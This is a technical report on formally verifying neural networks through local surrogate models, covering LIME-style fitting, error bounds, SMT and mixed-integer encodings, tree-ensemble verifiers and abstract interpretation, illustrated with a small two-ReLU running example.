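# Formal verification of local surrogate models of neural networks: encodings, guarantees and cost

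## Networks, local surrogates and proofs over an input region

Formal verification of a neural network means proving mathematically that its output meets a stated condition for every input in a given set. The set usually contains infinitely many inputs, so testing examples cannot prove the condition. Provers can work on the network directly, but the computation quickly becomes impractical as networks grow. An alternative is to replace the network, within a small region of the input space, with a simpler model called a local surrogate, such as a linear function, a small decision tree or a polynomial. Proving a condition about the surrogate takes comparatively little computation. The result applies to the network only if a second proof bounds the difference between the two models in that region, and this second proof requires analyzing the network itself.

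In this report, a surrogate is a model that copies a neural network. Engineers also use the word for a network that replaces a slow simulator. For example, Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues (2024) use it in *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* for a network that predicts stress in aircraft parts.

### The network, the region and the property

A neural network is a function f that turns one list of numbers into another through a chain of simple operations. Most of what follows needs only two kinds of operation, affine functions and ReLUs. An affine function multiplies each input by a constant, sums the results and adds another constant. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) returns the larger of its input and zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Networks built from these operations are piecewise linear, meaning that the input space splits into cells with flat sides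 and f is a single affine function within each cell. Some networks use smooth functions such as the sigmoid instead of the ReLU, and these are harder to handle exactly.

A network with two inputs and two ReLUs will serve as the running example:

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2)

The input region X is the bounded set of inputs that a proof covers. It is usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input, and in the example it is the unit square [0,1]². On that square, x1 + x2 is never negative, so the first ReLU passes its input through unchanged. The second ReLU's output is nonzero only where x1 exceeds x2. Therefore f = 2·x2 where x1 ≥ x2 and f = x1 + x2 where x1 ≤ x2, which can be written together as f = x2 + min(x1, x2). The output ranges from 0 along the edge x2 = 0 to 2 at the corner (1,1).

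A property is a condition that ties a network's outputs to its inputs. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, writes it as a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the outputs. *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain* expresses the same idea with a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, both described by linear constraints. The task is to decide whether f(x) lies in Y for all x in X. An input in X whose output falls outside Y is a counterexample. In one much-studied case, a network steers an aircraft away from others by scoring each possible manoeuvre and choosing the one with the lowest score. The property requires the score for doing nothing to stay below 1,500 when the other aircraft is slow and at least 55,947 feet away and the network's own aircraft is fast.

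People have to write such conditions themselves, and the conditions never fully describe correct behaviour. Albarghouthi points out that nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat. Verification therefore checks narrower properties, most often that small changes to an input do not change the prediction.

### Fitting a surrogate

The best-known recipe for a local surrogate comes from research on explaining predictions, where nobody was trying to prove anything. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) to show a user which features lay behind one particular prediction. The method generates artificial inputs, runs f on each to obtain a label, and fits a simple model g to the results. Among the simple models on offer it looks for the one that minimises

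L(f, g) + Ω(g), where L(f, g) = Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))² and π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

Here x is the input whose prediction needs explaining, and the sum runs over the sampled inputs z. D is a distance, and the width σ controls how fast a sample's influence falls with distance from x. The term Ω penalises complexity, such as the depth of a decision tree or the number of non-zero weights in a linear model. The original g acts on a list of zeros and ones that records which words or image patches are present, rather than on z itself. Comparing f and g over a region requires both to take the same inputs, so in the formula above g acts on z directly, as it can in a version of LIME for tabular data.

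This objective does not define a region. The weights shrink with distance but never reach zero, so distant samples still slightly affect the fit. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) traced a practical failure to this in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*. LIME for tabular data samples from the whole feature space and relies on the weights alone to make the result local, so the fitted line tends to follow the classifier's overall shape instead of its shape near x. Close to the explained points, LIME's average agreement with the classifier ranged from 0.64 to 0.89 across five data sets, out of a maximum of 1, compared with 0.79 to 0.98 for a surrogate that sampled around the nearest part of the decision boundary.

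Narrowing the kernel, the obvious remedy, can leave the surrogate with effectively one data point. In *S-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) set σ to 0.1 to explain a wine classifier. Nearly all the weight fell on the explained input, so the surrogate became a constant. For verification, it is simpler to first fix X as a box with hard edges and then draw the samples inside it.

### Average error and largest error

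A proof over X needs the largest error anywhere in X, but LIME's loss is an average, even when the samples are well chosen. The usual measure of success, which according to Gaudel and colleagues is R² (the share of the variation in f's outputs that g accounts for), is also an average. A model that does well on these averages may still have a large error somewhere in X.

The running example shows this on a small scale. Sample the unit square densely and evenly, give every sample the same weight, and fit an affine function by least squares. The result is 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 − 1/6. Its R² is about 0.94 and its root-mean-square error about 0.12, yet at the corners (1,0) and (0,1) it is wrong by a third. Now lower the constant slightly:

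g(x1, x2) = 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.25

The average fit gets worse (root-mean-square error 0.14, R² about 0.91) and the largest error shrinks to a quarter. To see why, rewrite the minimum as min(x1, x2) = (x1 + x2 − |x1 − x2|)/2. Then f = 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 − |x1 − x2|/2, and subtracting g gives

f − g = 0.25 − |x1 − x2|/2

On the unit square, |x1 − x2| takes every value from 0 to 1, so f − g ranges from +0.25 on the diagonal x1 = x2, where g is too low, to −0.25 at the corners (1,0) and (0,1), where g is too high. The error bound ε, a number that |f − g| never exceeds in X, is exactly 0.25.

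No other affine function has a smaller maximum error on this square. For f, the corner values satisfy f(0,0) + f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) = 0 + 2 − 0 − 1 = 1, while the same expression is 0 for any affine function. The absolute errors at the four corners must therefore total at least 1, so at least one of them is 0.25 or more.

The average and maximum errors can be much further apart in less tidy cases. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, trained a network to imitate a wavy function of one variable from 1,000 random samples. The average error was 0.0028 and the maximum was 0.19, nearly seventy times as large.

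ReLUs make such gaps easy to produce. The expression (h/w)·[ReLU(x − a) − 2·ReLU(x − a − w) + ReLU(x − a − 2w)] is zero up to a, rises to h, falls back to zero at a + 2w and stays there. If a network contains this spike and no sample lands on it, no fitting procedure can detect it. As the spike narrows, its contribution to the average error approaches zero, but the largest error remains h.

Berner and colleagues proved a lower bound that formalizes this kind of difficulty. It applies to any algorithm that must reconstruct any ReLU network of a given size to within 1/1024 everywhere on the unit cube, using only the network's outputs at chosen points. For networks with d inputs, L layers of width at most 3d and weights no larger than c, the algorithm needs at least 2^d · c^(dL) · (3d)^(d(L−2)) points. For d = 15, L = 7 and c = 2, that is more than the number of atoms in the universe, even if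 the algorithm chooses each point based on earlier outputs. If a small mean-square error is enough, the number of samples grows only polynomially with d.

The theorem is about learning networks and covers the worst case over all networks of the given size, so a particular f may be much easier to learn. It still bears on surrogates, because a method that could fit g from samples alone and guarantee a small ε for every such network would be the algorithm that the theorem rules out at realistic sample sizes. A certain bound therefore requires more than samples, normally the network's weights. The alternative is to accept a statement that holds only with high probability over most of the region. Airbus had relied on random sampling around each test point to check its stress-predicting networks. Ducoffe and colleagues describe that practice as partial and computationally demanding, as would be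 expected with 216 inputs to vary.

### Two things to prove

A guarantee about f by way of g rests on two separate statements:

- (A) g has the property on X with room to spare.
- (B) |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε for every x in X.

Proving an upper bound on the output requires a margin of ε. If g(x) ≤ c − ε throughout X, and f never exceeds g by more than ε, then f(x) ≤ c throughout X. In the running example, g is affine with positive coefficients, so its maximum on the square is 1.75, at the corner (1,1). Adding ε = 0.25 proves that f never exceeds 2 on the square. This is also the true maximum of f, though a bound obtained this way is generally looser. Other properties need different margins, and for some, such as monotonicity, a small ε does not help, because f can stay close to an increasing g and still decrease in places.

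Statement (A) is a theorem about g alone and would hold even if g imitated the network badly. Only (B) concerns the network. Deciding whether (B) holds is the fidelity query, which is itself a verification problem involving two functions evaluated on the same input. Albarghouthi describes a similar problem, in which an engineer wants to replace an image classifier with a smaller, faster one and asks whether the two always agree on the label. Requiring agreement on all possible inputs is too strict, because most combinations of pixels are noise and their labels don't matter, so he requires it only for images near a chosen finite set. The fidelity query is also local, but it checks whether numerical outputs agree within a tolerance rather than whether labels match.

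### Solvers and sets

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver decides whether a logical formula over numbers has a solution. To prove a property, we write a formula whose solutions are the points x in X with outputs outside Y. If there is no solution, the property holds on all of X, and any solution is a counterexample. For (B), the formula describes a point of X where |f − g| exceeds ε. In the running example there is no such point for ε = 0.25, while for ε = 0.2 the solver could return (1,0), where f is 0 and g is 0.25. The difficulty of solving the formula depends heavily on the arithmetic it contains. ReLU networks and affine surrogates need only linear inequalities joined by "and", "or" and "not". Albarghouthi notes that deciding such formulas is already NP-complete, meaning that no known algorithm is fast on every instance, although good solvers cope with many large ones. With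 polynomial inequalities, the best known algorithms take doubly exponential time in the worst case, and with exponentials and logarithms the problem becomes undecidable.

Abstract interpretation, a framework that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977 for analysing programs, avoids the search. It passes a whole set of inputs through the model one operation at a time and, at every step, computes a simple shape that contains every possible value. The simplest shape is an interval. A ReLU turns the interval from l to u into the one from ReLU(l) to ReLU(u), and affine functions have a similar rule. The property holds if the final shape lies inside Y. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the shape may be larger than the true set of outputs. Albarghouthi gives the example of a tiny network that adds its input to the negative of that input and so always outputs 0. For inputs between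 0 and 1, intervals give an output range from −1 to 1, because they don't capture that both terms depend on the same input.

A verification method is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if it always reaches a verdict, given enough time and memory. An SMT solver for linear arithmetic is both, while abstract interpretation with intervals is sound but incomplete. Ducoffe and colleagues use both kinds of method on the Airbus networks. They first search for counterexamples with attacks that need little compute, then apply an incomplete method that bounds the outputs, and finally run a complete solver on the remaining cases. Someone working with a surrogate can likewise use one tool for (A) and another for (B). An incomplete tool for either step at most leaves some true properties unproved, but an unsound one invalidates the whole result. Soundness also depends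 on the arithmetic in the model. Most proofs treat inputs and weights as real numbers, while deployed networks compute with rounded ones. Albarghouthi cites work by Jia and Rinard from 2020 showing that a network with a valid proof over the reals may still violate the property when its computations are rounded.

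## Encoding a surrogate for an SMT solver

Checking statement (A) with an SMT solver requires encoding the region, the surrogate and the property as constraints on numeric variables, so that any solution disproves (A).

### Searching for a violation

For the claim that g(x) lies in Y for every x in X, the formula describes a point that breaks it:

x is in X, and y = g(x), and y is not in Y

Albarghouthi's general rule is that a formula is true for all values of its variables if and only if its negation has no solution. Negation also removes the phrase "for every", which is what makes large formulas hard to solve. For this reason, Abate, Ahmed and colleagues (2020) search for violations when they verify Lyapunov functions in *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks*. A Lyapunov function proves that a physical system settles into a resting state. It must meet two conditions everywhere,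 and breaking either one disqualifies it, so they send the solver two small queries instead of one large one.

In the running example, g(x1, x2) = 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.25 and ε = 0.25. To prove that f never exceeds 2.1 on the unit square, it is enough to show that g + 0.25 never does. The query is

0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1, 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1, y = 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.25, y + 0.25 > 2.1

The last two constraints together require 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 to exceed 2.1, but the limits on the inputs keep that sum at or below 2. There is no solution, which proves the bound. In general a run can end in four ways:

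- Unsat: the constraints have no solution, so g has the property everywhere in X.
- Sat: the constraints have a solution. The solver returns it, and it is a counterexample for g.
- Unknown: the solver gave up, usually because it has no complete procedure for the arithmetic in the formula.
- Timeout: the run hit its time limit. The property may be true or false.

A counterexample for g may not be a counterexample for f. If the limit in the query drops from 2.1 to 1.9, the answer becomes sat. The solver might return (1, 1), where f is 2 and also breaks the limit. It might instead return (0.9, 1), where g + 0.25 is 1.95 but f is 1.9, which is within the limit. That second point is a spurious counterexample, even though f breaks the limit elsewhere. One has to run f on the returned point before drawing any conclusion about the network.

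Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, applies such queries to trained sums of decision trees that predict from four measurements whether the ground at a site will slide sideways in an earthquake. One condition forbids a positive prediction wherever the groundwater is deeper than 5 metres. Another forbids it at sites that have weak shaking and are more than 2.5 kilometres from the nearest free face, such as a river bank. Only 4 of the 7,291 sites in the data meet that description, so testing on the data would barely have checked this condition. The solver Z3 found violations of both, and of two further conditions, in a model with 82.5% accuracy.

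One further condition is that stronger shaking must never lower the predicted risk. This compares the model's outputs at two inputs, so the formula needs a copy of the model's constraints for each input. Kumar could retrain the model to satisfy this condition, but its accuracy dropped to 69.3%. Retraining helps less with a surrogate, because if f breaks the condition, any g that satisfies it must differ from f somewhere.

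### Constraints for each kind of surrogate

A box over d inputs takes 2d inequalities, a lower and an upper bound for each input. The surrogate adds the constraints below, where y is its output.

| Surrogate | Constraints | Number | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affine function | y = weighted sum of inputs + constant | 1 equation | Linear real arithmetic |
| Decision tree with k leaves | conditions on the path to a leaf ⇒ y = value of that leaf | k implications | Linear real arithmetic |
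| Ensemble of B trees with k leaves each | the same for every tree, and y = sum of the trees' outputs | B·k implications, 1 equation | Linear real arithmetic |
| ReLU network with N neurons | a weighted sum and a two-way case for each neuron, and an equation for y | N + 1 equations, 2N implications | Linear real arithmetic |
| Polynomial | y = p(x) | 1 equation | Nonlinear real arithmetic |

An affine surrogate requires no case splits. If X is a box and the property is a limit on the output, no solver is needed, because the maximum lies at the corner that takes the upper limit of every input with a positive weight and the lower limit of every input with a negative one. Solvers become useful when X has a more complicated shape or the property combines several conditions.

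In a decision tree, each internal node usually compares one input with a threshold, so the points that reach a given leaf form a box. The boxes cover X without overlapping, so exactly one implication applies to any input. Kumar writes the same encoding as nested if-then-else expressions. Linear arithmetic also allows more flexible trees, with affine functions at the leaves or splits that combine several inputs. The running example f is such a tree, with one split, x1 ≥ x2, and the functions 2·x2 and x1 + x2 at its two leaves.

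An ensemble needs an output variable for each tree and one equation to add them up. A random forest, which averages trees trained separately, also divides by the number of trees, B, which keeps the equation linear. Many classifiers then convert the sum into a probability with an exponential function. Kumar avoids encoding the exponential by using the sum itself, since the model predicts a slide exactly when the sum is positive.

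For a neuron in a ReLU network, let z be the weighted sum coming in and a the value going out. The two-way case is

(z > 0 ⇒ a = z) and (z ≤ 0 ⇒ a = 0)

Albarghouthi shows that this encoding is exact, meaning that every solution corresponds to a real run of the network and every run to a solution. The formula's length grows in proportion to the number of neurons and connections, but the number of ways to combine the cases can reach 2^N. *Using Z3 for Formal Modeling and Verification of FNN Global Robustness* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2023) goes through these combinations outside the solver and runs a separate Z3 query for each. It keeps their number manageable by using networks with an activation function that switches neurons on and off in groups.

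A solver that receives the whole formula is designed to avoid going through every combination. In the method Albarghouthi describes, it first treats each inequality as a true-or-false variable and ignores the arithmetic. It might, for example, set both x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 10 to true. A separate routine for linear arithmetic then checks these inequalities together and finds that no number satisfies both. The solver adds a rule that forbids this assignment and tries again. It returns sat if the arithmetic routine finds that an assignment is consistent, or unsat if the rules exclude every assignment.

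### Polynomials and exponentials

A polynomial surrogate can be encoded as a single equation, but a polynomial of degree 3 in 10 inputs has up to 286 terms. The encoding also requires nonlinear arithmetic because the polynomial multiplies variables together. Abate and colleagues use Z3, which has a sound and complete procedure for polynomial arithmetic. Their networks use squaring as the activation function, so the functions they verify are polynomials. On four systems with two or three variables, verification took between 0.08 and 33 seconds.

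Their results also suggest that a higher degree makes the problem harder. Networks with one hidden layer are quadratic, and a second layer raises the degree to four. On the two largest domains tested for one of the systems, 11 of the 12 runs with one layer succeeded, while all ten runs with two layers timed out. The solver may not be the only cause, because the method retrains the network after every counterexample and a run also failed if it reached 100 rounds of retraining.

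SMT solvers have no complete procedure for exponentials or sines, so a surrogate that contains them needs an approximation. δ-complete solvers allow a small numerical slack δ in the constraints. Their unsat answers are still proofs, but Abate and colleagues note that these solvers can return spurious counterexamples.

Another option is to replace the curve with a set of boxes that contain it, as Albarghouthi does for the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The sigmoid always increases, so for z between 0 and 1 its value lies between σ(0) = 0.5 and σ(1) ≈ 0.731. The constraint for this range allows any output from 0.5 to 0.74, with the upper limit rounded up so that it excludes no true value. Similar constraints cover the other ranges of z. Because the boxes contain the whole curve, an unsat answer still proves the property. A sat answer, however, may use an output that the sigmoid never produces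 for that input. Narrower ranges reduce this risk but add cases.

An encoding can sometimes leave out a surrogate's exponentials. *MoËT* (Vasic, Petrovic et al., 2019) imitates a trained network with several decision trees and a gate that picks one of them for each input. The gate computes a linear score for each tree, applies a softmax to the scores and picks the tree with the largest result. The softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the encoding can compare them directly and stay within linear arithmetic.

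Vasic and colleagues used Z3 to prove that a tree-based surrogate keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart for ten steps, assuming a linear approximation of the physics. The proofs took 5.5 to 11.7 seconds with two trees and up to 336 seconds with eight. They apply only to the surrogate and do not establish whether the original network would keep the pole balanced.

### Mixed-integer constraints and input bounds

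The first four surrogates in the table can also go to a solver for mixed-integer linear programming (MILP). These solvers maximise or minimise a linear expression subject to linear constraints, with some variables limited to whole numbers. They have no "or", but a variable s that must be 0 or 1 can replace it. Suppose that z, the weighted sum entering a ReLU, stays between l and u over the whole region, with l below zero and u above. The neuron's output a then satisfies

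a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u·s, a ≤ z − l·(1 − s)

The constraints force a = z and z ≥ 0 when s = 1, and a = 0 and z ≤ 0 when s = 0. The limits l and u don't have to be exact, but they must hold throughout X. If u is too small, the constraints exclude values the network can produce on X, and a proof based on them is unsound.

These limits can also remove cases. If l is zero or more, the neuron is always active and a = z. If u is zero or less, the neuron is always inactive and a = 0. Neither needs an s, or a two-way case in the SMT version. Albarghouthi suggests computing the limits with abstract interpretation before calling the solver. He also mentions training networks so that most of their ReLUs never switch. A small region also helps, because z varies less and fewer neurons can switch.

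Trees need one 0–1 variable per leaf. These variables add up to 1, and y is the sum of each leaf's value times its variable. If the path to a leaf with variable s requires x1 ≤ 0.5, and x1 has upper limit 1, the constraint is x1 ≤ 0.5 + 0.5·(1 − s), which has no effect unless the leaf is selected (s = 1). MILP solvers accept ≤ but not <, so a point on a threshold may be assigned to a leaf on either side. Proofs remain valid because this only adds possibilities, but a counterexample on a threshold may not be genuine.

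Albarghouthi regards the SMT and MILP forms as equivalent for linear arithmetic and says that MILP solvers may sometimes be faster. *Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles* (2020) compared them on 14 problems involving classifiers of handwritten digits, and MILP solved all 14 while SMT timed out on every one. These problems are quite different from checking a single tree or affine function, so the result may not carry over. However, SMT can combine several theories, for example to model the exact bits of computer arithmetic. Z3 also uses exact fractions in linear problems, whereas most MILP solvers use rounded numbers and accept small violations of the constraints, so a formal proof that relies on them needs a separate check of the rounding.

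### The fidelity query

All of this applies to statement (B) as well, except that the formula now contains both models. Albarghouthi's general encoding allows any number of models in one property, so f and g can share the same input variables. In the running example, the first ReLU is always active on the unit square, so x1 + x2 can stand in for its output. The input to the second ReLU, q = x1 − x2, ranges from −1 to 1, so its two cases remain. With b for the output of the second ReLU and e for the error, the query is:

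- 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1
- q = x1 − x2
- (q > 0 ⇒ b = q) and (q ≤ 0 ⇒ b = 0)
- e = (x1 + x2 − b) − (0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.25)
- e > 0.25 or e < −0.25

If q is positive, the error is e = 0.25 − q/2. It exceeds 0.25 only if q is negative, and falls below −0.25 only if q is above 1, which the square does not allow. If q is zero or negative, then e = 0.25 + q/2, which exceeds 0.25 only if q is positive and falls below −0.25 only if q is below −1. All four cases are impossible, so the answer is unsat and the error bound of 0.25 is proved.

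In MILP form, the second ReLU becomes b ≥ 0, b ≥ q, b ≤ s and b ≤ q + 1 − s. The solver can then maximise and minimise e, which gives 0.25 and −0.25. This finds the smallest valid ε instead of testing a guess, which is convenient when ε is not known in advance.

A small decision tree can replace the affine surrogate. Split the square at 0.5 on each input and use these four implications:

- x1 ≤ 0.5 and x2 ≤ 0.5 ⇒ y = 0.5
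- x1 > 0.5 and x2 ≤ 0.5 ⇒ y = 0.5
- x1 ≤ 0.5 and x2 > 0.5 ⇒ y = 1.0
- x1 > 0.5 and x2 > 0.5 ⇒ y = 1.5

The smallest error bound for this tree is 0.5, twice that of the affine surrogate. Within each of the four boxes, f varies over a range of width 1 and the leaf value is the midpoint of that range, so no other constants would give a smaller error bound. The largest leaf value plus the error bound is 1.5 + 0.5 = 2, so the tree happens to give the same upper limit on f as the affine surrogate.

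The fidelity query for the tree has more cases, since four leaves and two ReLU cases make eight combinations. Two of these are impossible because q must be positive when x1 is above 0.5 and x2 is not, and negative when x2 is above 0.5 and x1 is not. The solver has to rule out a violation in the other six.

### Tree ensembles

An ensemble of B trees, each of depth h, has up to 2^(h·B) combinations of one leaf per tree, compared with up to 2^h leaves in a single tree. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes two early approaches, by Einziger and colleagues and by Sato and colleagues, that give the ensemble to an SMT solver. Other tools use the fact that each leaf covers a box-shaped region of the input space. If a leaf in one tree requires x ≤ 0 and a leaf in another requires x > 5, no input reaches both, and a program can discard the pair by comparing the two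 thresholds.

*Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2019) presents VoTE, a tool that goes through the trees one after another and tracks the box of inputs that reach all the leaves chosen so far. If the box becomes empty, VoTE abandons that combination of leaves. After the last tree, the ensemble's output is constant on the remaining box, and VoTE checks the property there.

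VoTE was tested on random forests and on gradient boosting machines, where each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The tests checked whether small changes to an input could make the prediction wrong. One set of models predicted vehicle collisions from six inputs, each of which could vary by 0.05. The other set recognised handwritten digits from 784 pixels, with only a 5 by 5 pixel window varying at a time. The times below are in seconds and cover the whole test set, which is 3,000 regions for the collision models.

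| Model | Trees | Depth | Collisions | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 20 | 10 | 56 | 254 |
| Random forest | 25 | 10 | 286 | 1,217 |
| Random forest | 20 | 20 | 367 | 391 |
| Random forest | 25 | 20 | 2,520 | 1,552 |
| Gradient boosting | 25 | 10 | 69 | 82 |

Verification time doesn't depend only on the number and depth of the trees. When Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani added noisy examples to the collision data, the forest with 25 trees of depth 20 took 53,387 seconds instead of 2,520. They found that the original forests had many branches shorter than the maximum depth, and so fewer combinations to check. Even the slower run took only about 18 seconds per region.

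The size of the region matters at least as much. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani also tried to list every possible combination of leaves over the digit models' entire input space. This worked for up to four trees of depth 10, but they stopped the run with five trees after 72 hours. With 784 pixels, two trees seldom test the same one, so few combinations of leaves are contradictory. A local surrogate avoids much of this problem, because a small X overlaps only some of the leaves and the rest can be ignored.

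Some properties can be proved without the full search. Adding up the largest leaf value of each tree gives an upper bound on the ensemble's output, and adding up the smallest gives a lower bound. VoTE used these bounds to prove in a fraction of a second that every random forest outputs probabilities between 0 and 1. These bounds were too loose for gradient boosting, where the full search took between 2 and 8,750 seconds on the collision models and could not finish on the digit models.

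*Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (2019) represents the problem as a graph. Each leaf whose box overlaps the region is a node, and an edge connects two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap. A box is an interval on each axis, and if every two intervals in a set overlap, they all share a point. A single input can therefore reach a set of leaves, one from each tree, whenever every pair in the set is connected. Finding the possible outputs means finding these fully connected sets, called cliques.

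*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) presents Veritas, a tool that searches for the clique with the largest output. Veritas builds cliques one tree at a time. For each partial clique, it adds up the leaf values chosen so far and, for every remaining tree, the largest leaf value still compatible with them. This total is never lower than the output of any full clique that extends the partial one, so Veritas extends the partial clique with the highest total first. If it runs out of time, the highest total is still a valid upper bound on the ensemble's output. This bound may be enough for statement (A) if it leaves the margin of ε.

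More recently, *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reported a similar spread of times, with verification by a MILP solver taking between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, depending mostly on the data set. Boosted trees again seemed easier to verify than random forests.

Veritas can also maximise the difference between two ensembles. If both receive the same input, this is the fidelity query, so Veritas could bound the error of a small ensemble that imitates a larger one. It cannot bound the error when f is a neural network, because a ReLU network divides the input space along slanted boundaries and its output varies within each piece. The fast methods for trees therefore help with statement (A), but statement (B) still needs a solver or a bounding method that can handle the network.

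## Bounding outputs with abstract interpretation

An SMT solver answers the fidelity query exactly, but it may have to check a very large number of ReLU cases. Abstract interpretation avoids that search, but its bounds may be wider than the true ones. How much wider depends on the shape used to enclose the values at each layer. Intervals are the simplest. Zonotopes and linear bounds take more computation, but they also record how values depend on one another.

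### Intervals

Intervals bound an affine function by its values at the two extreme corners of a box, and a ReLU by its values at the two ends of its input interval. In the running example, f = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2) on the unit square, the steps are:

- x1 + x2 lies in [0, 2] and x1 − x2 lies in [−1, 1].
- After the ReLUs, these become [0, 2] and [0, 1].
- The difference lies in [0 − 1, 2 − 0] = [−1, 2].

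The true range is [0, 2]. An output of −1 would require the first ReLU to be 0, which happens only at (0, 0), and the second to be 1, which happens only at (1, 0). No input satisfies both conditions, but interval analysis does not track which inputs produce which values.

This makes intervals a poor tool for the fidelity query, where f and g depend on the same inputs and should be nearly equal. The surrogate g = 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.25 ranges from −0.25 to 1.75. Even with the exact range of f, subtracting the two intervals only bounds f − g between −1.75 and 2.25, although it stays within ±0.25.

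### Zonotopes

A zonotope represents each value as a constant plus multiples of noise variables that range from −1 to 1, and values that depend on the same input share noise variables. For the unit square, x1 = 0.5 + 0.5·n1 and x2 = 0.5 + 0.5·n2. Affine functions can be applied exactly to the constants and coefficients, so x1 − x1 gives exactly 0. A value's bounds are its constant plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients.

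Albarghouthi shows how this helps to compare two outputs of a classifier. Suppose the scores for two labels are 2 + n1 and 4 + n1 + n2. Their intervals, [1, 3] and [2, 6], overlap, so we cannot tell from the intervals alone whether the second label always wins. Subtracting the first score from the second cancels n1 and leaves 2 + n2, which is never below 1, so the second label always wins.

A ReLU needs an approximation only if its input t, with bounds l and u, can be both negative and positive (l < 0 < u). Its graph then has a bend, and a zonotope has to enclose it in a parallelogram. Albarghouthi uses a parallelogram with lower side λ·t and upper side λ·(t − l), both with slope λ = u/(u − l). The resulting zonotope is λ·t + η + η·ε, where η = −λ·l/2 is half the vertical distance between the two sides and ε is a new noise variable.

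In the running example, the second ReLU receives x1 − x2 = 0.5·n1 − 0.5·n2, with l = −1 and u = 1. Thus λ = 0.5 and η = 0.25, and the approximated output is 0.25 + 0.25·n1 − 0.25·n2 + 0.25·n3. The first ReLU is always active and passes on 1 + 0.5·n1 + 0.5·n2. Subtracting gives

f = 0.75 + 0.25·n1 + 0.75·n2 − 0.25·n3

The coefficients add up to 1.25 in absolute value, so f lies in [−0.5, 2]. That halves the excess at the lower end.

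Zonotopes can still give looser bounds than intervals at some steps. The parallelogram extends below zero, so it gives the second ReLU, taken alone, a range of [−0.5, 1], while intervals give [0, 1]. A program can compute both and keep the tighter limit.

### Linear bounds

The smallest convex shape that contains the graph of a ReLU between l and u is a triangle. Its sides are y = 0, y = t and the line from (l, 0) to (u, u). Albarghouthi describes a method that uses such shapes throughout the network, but it has to solve a linear program whenever it needs the limits of a value. Two well-known methods avoid this by keeping one line below the ReLU and one above it. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced CROWN, and Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*,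 introduced DeepPoly. LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, treat the two analyses as equivalent. Both are forms of linear bound propagation, and for l < 0 < u they use

s·t ≤ ReLU(t) ≤ u·(t − l)/(u − l), with any slope s from 0 to 1

The lower line is valid because s·t is at most t when t is positive and at most 0 when t is negative. The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, and the graph bends below it.

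The running example subtracts the second ReLU, so an upper bound on f needs the ReLU's lower line, and a lower bound on f needs its upper line:

- f ≤ x1 + x2 − s·(x1 − x2) = (1 − s)·x1 + (1 + s)·x2
- f ≥ x1 + x2 − (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 = 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.5

On the unit square, the first expression is at most 2 for every value of s, and the second is at least −0.5. The resulting range is [−0.5, 2], the same as with zonotopes.

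Deeper networks need several rounds of this substitution. For each neuron, DeepPoly stores numeric lower and upper bounds, l and u, and a lower and an upper affine expression in other neurons (*Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*, 2025). To bound the output, it uses a procedure called back-substitution, which first writes the output in terms of the last hidden layer. It then replaces each neuron there with its lower or upper expression, depending on the sign of the neuron's coefficient, and repeats this layer by layer until only the inputs remain. Each ReLU's lines depend on its l and u, so DeepPoly has to run back-substitution for the earlier layers first. For m layers of n neurons, Zhang and colleagues put the total time on the order of m²·n³, whereas the number of ReLU cases can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

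The last step turns the affine expressions into numbers. If X is a box, each expression reaches its extreme values at corners. For a Euclidean ball of radius r, *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) gives the maximum as the expression's value at the centre plus r times the length of its coefficient vector.

CROWN also handles smooth activation functions by bounding them between straight lines. Where a sigmoid curves downwards, any tangent lies above it and the line between its end points lies below it. For inputs between 0 and 1, the tangent at 0.5 and the line between the end points are never more than 0.009 apart, whereas a single box over the same inputs would allow any output from 0.5 to about 0.73. If the input can have either sign, the curve bends both ways, and CROWN uses a binary search to find suitable tangents through the end points.

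### Linear bounds as a surrogate

Setting s = 0.5 in the running example makes the upper bound 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2, which is g + 0.25. The lower bound, 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.5, is g − 0.25. Linear bound propagation therefore produces the surrogate g and proves its error bound of 0.25 in one calculation, without samples or a solver. No affine function can have a smaller error bound for f on this square. Substituting n1 = 2·x1 − 1 and n2 = 2·x2 − 1 into the zonotope gives the same result, in the form g − 0.25·n3.

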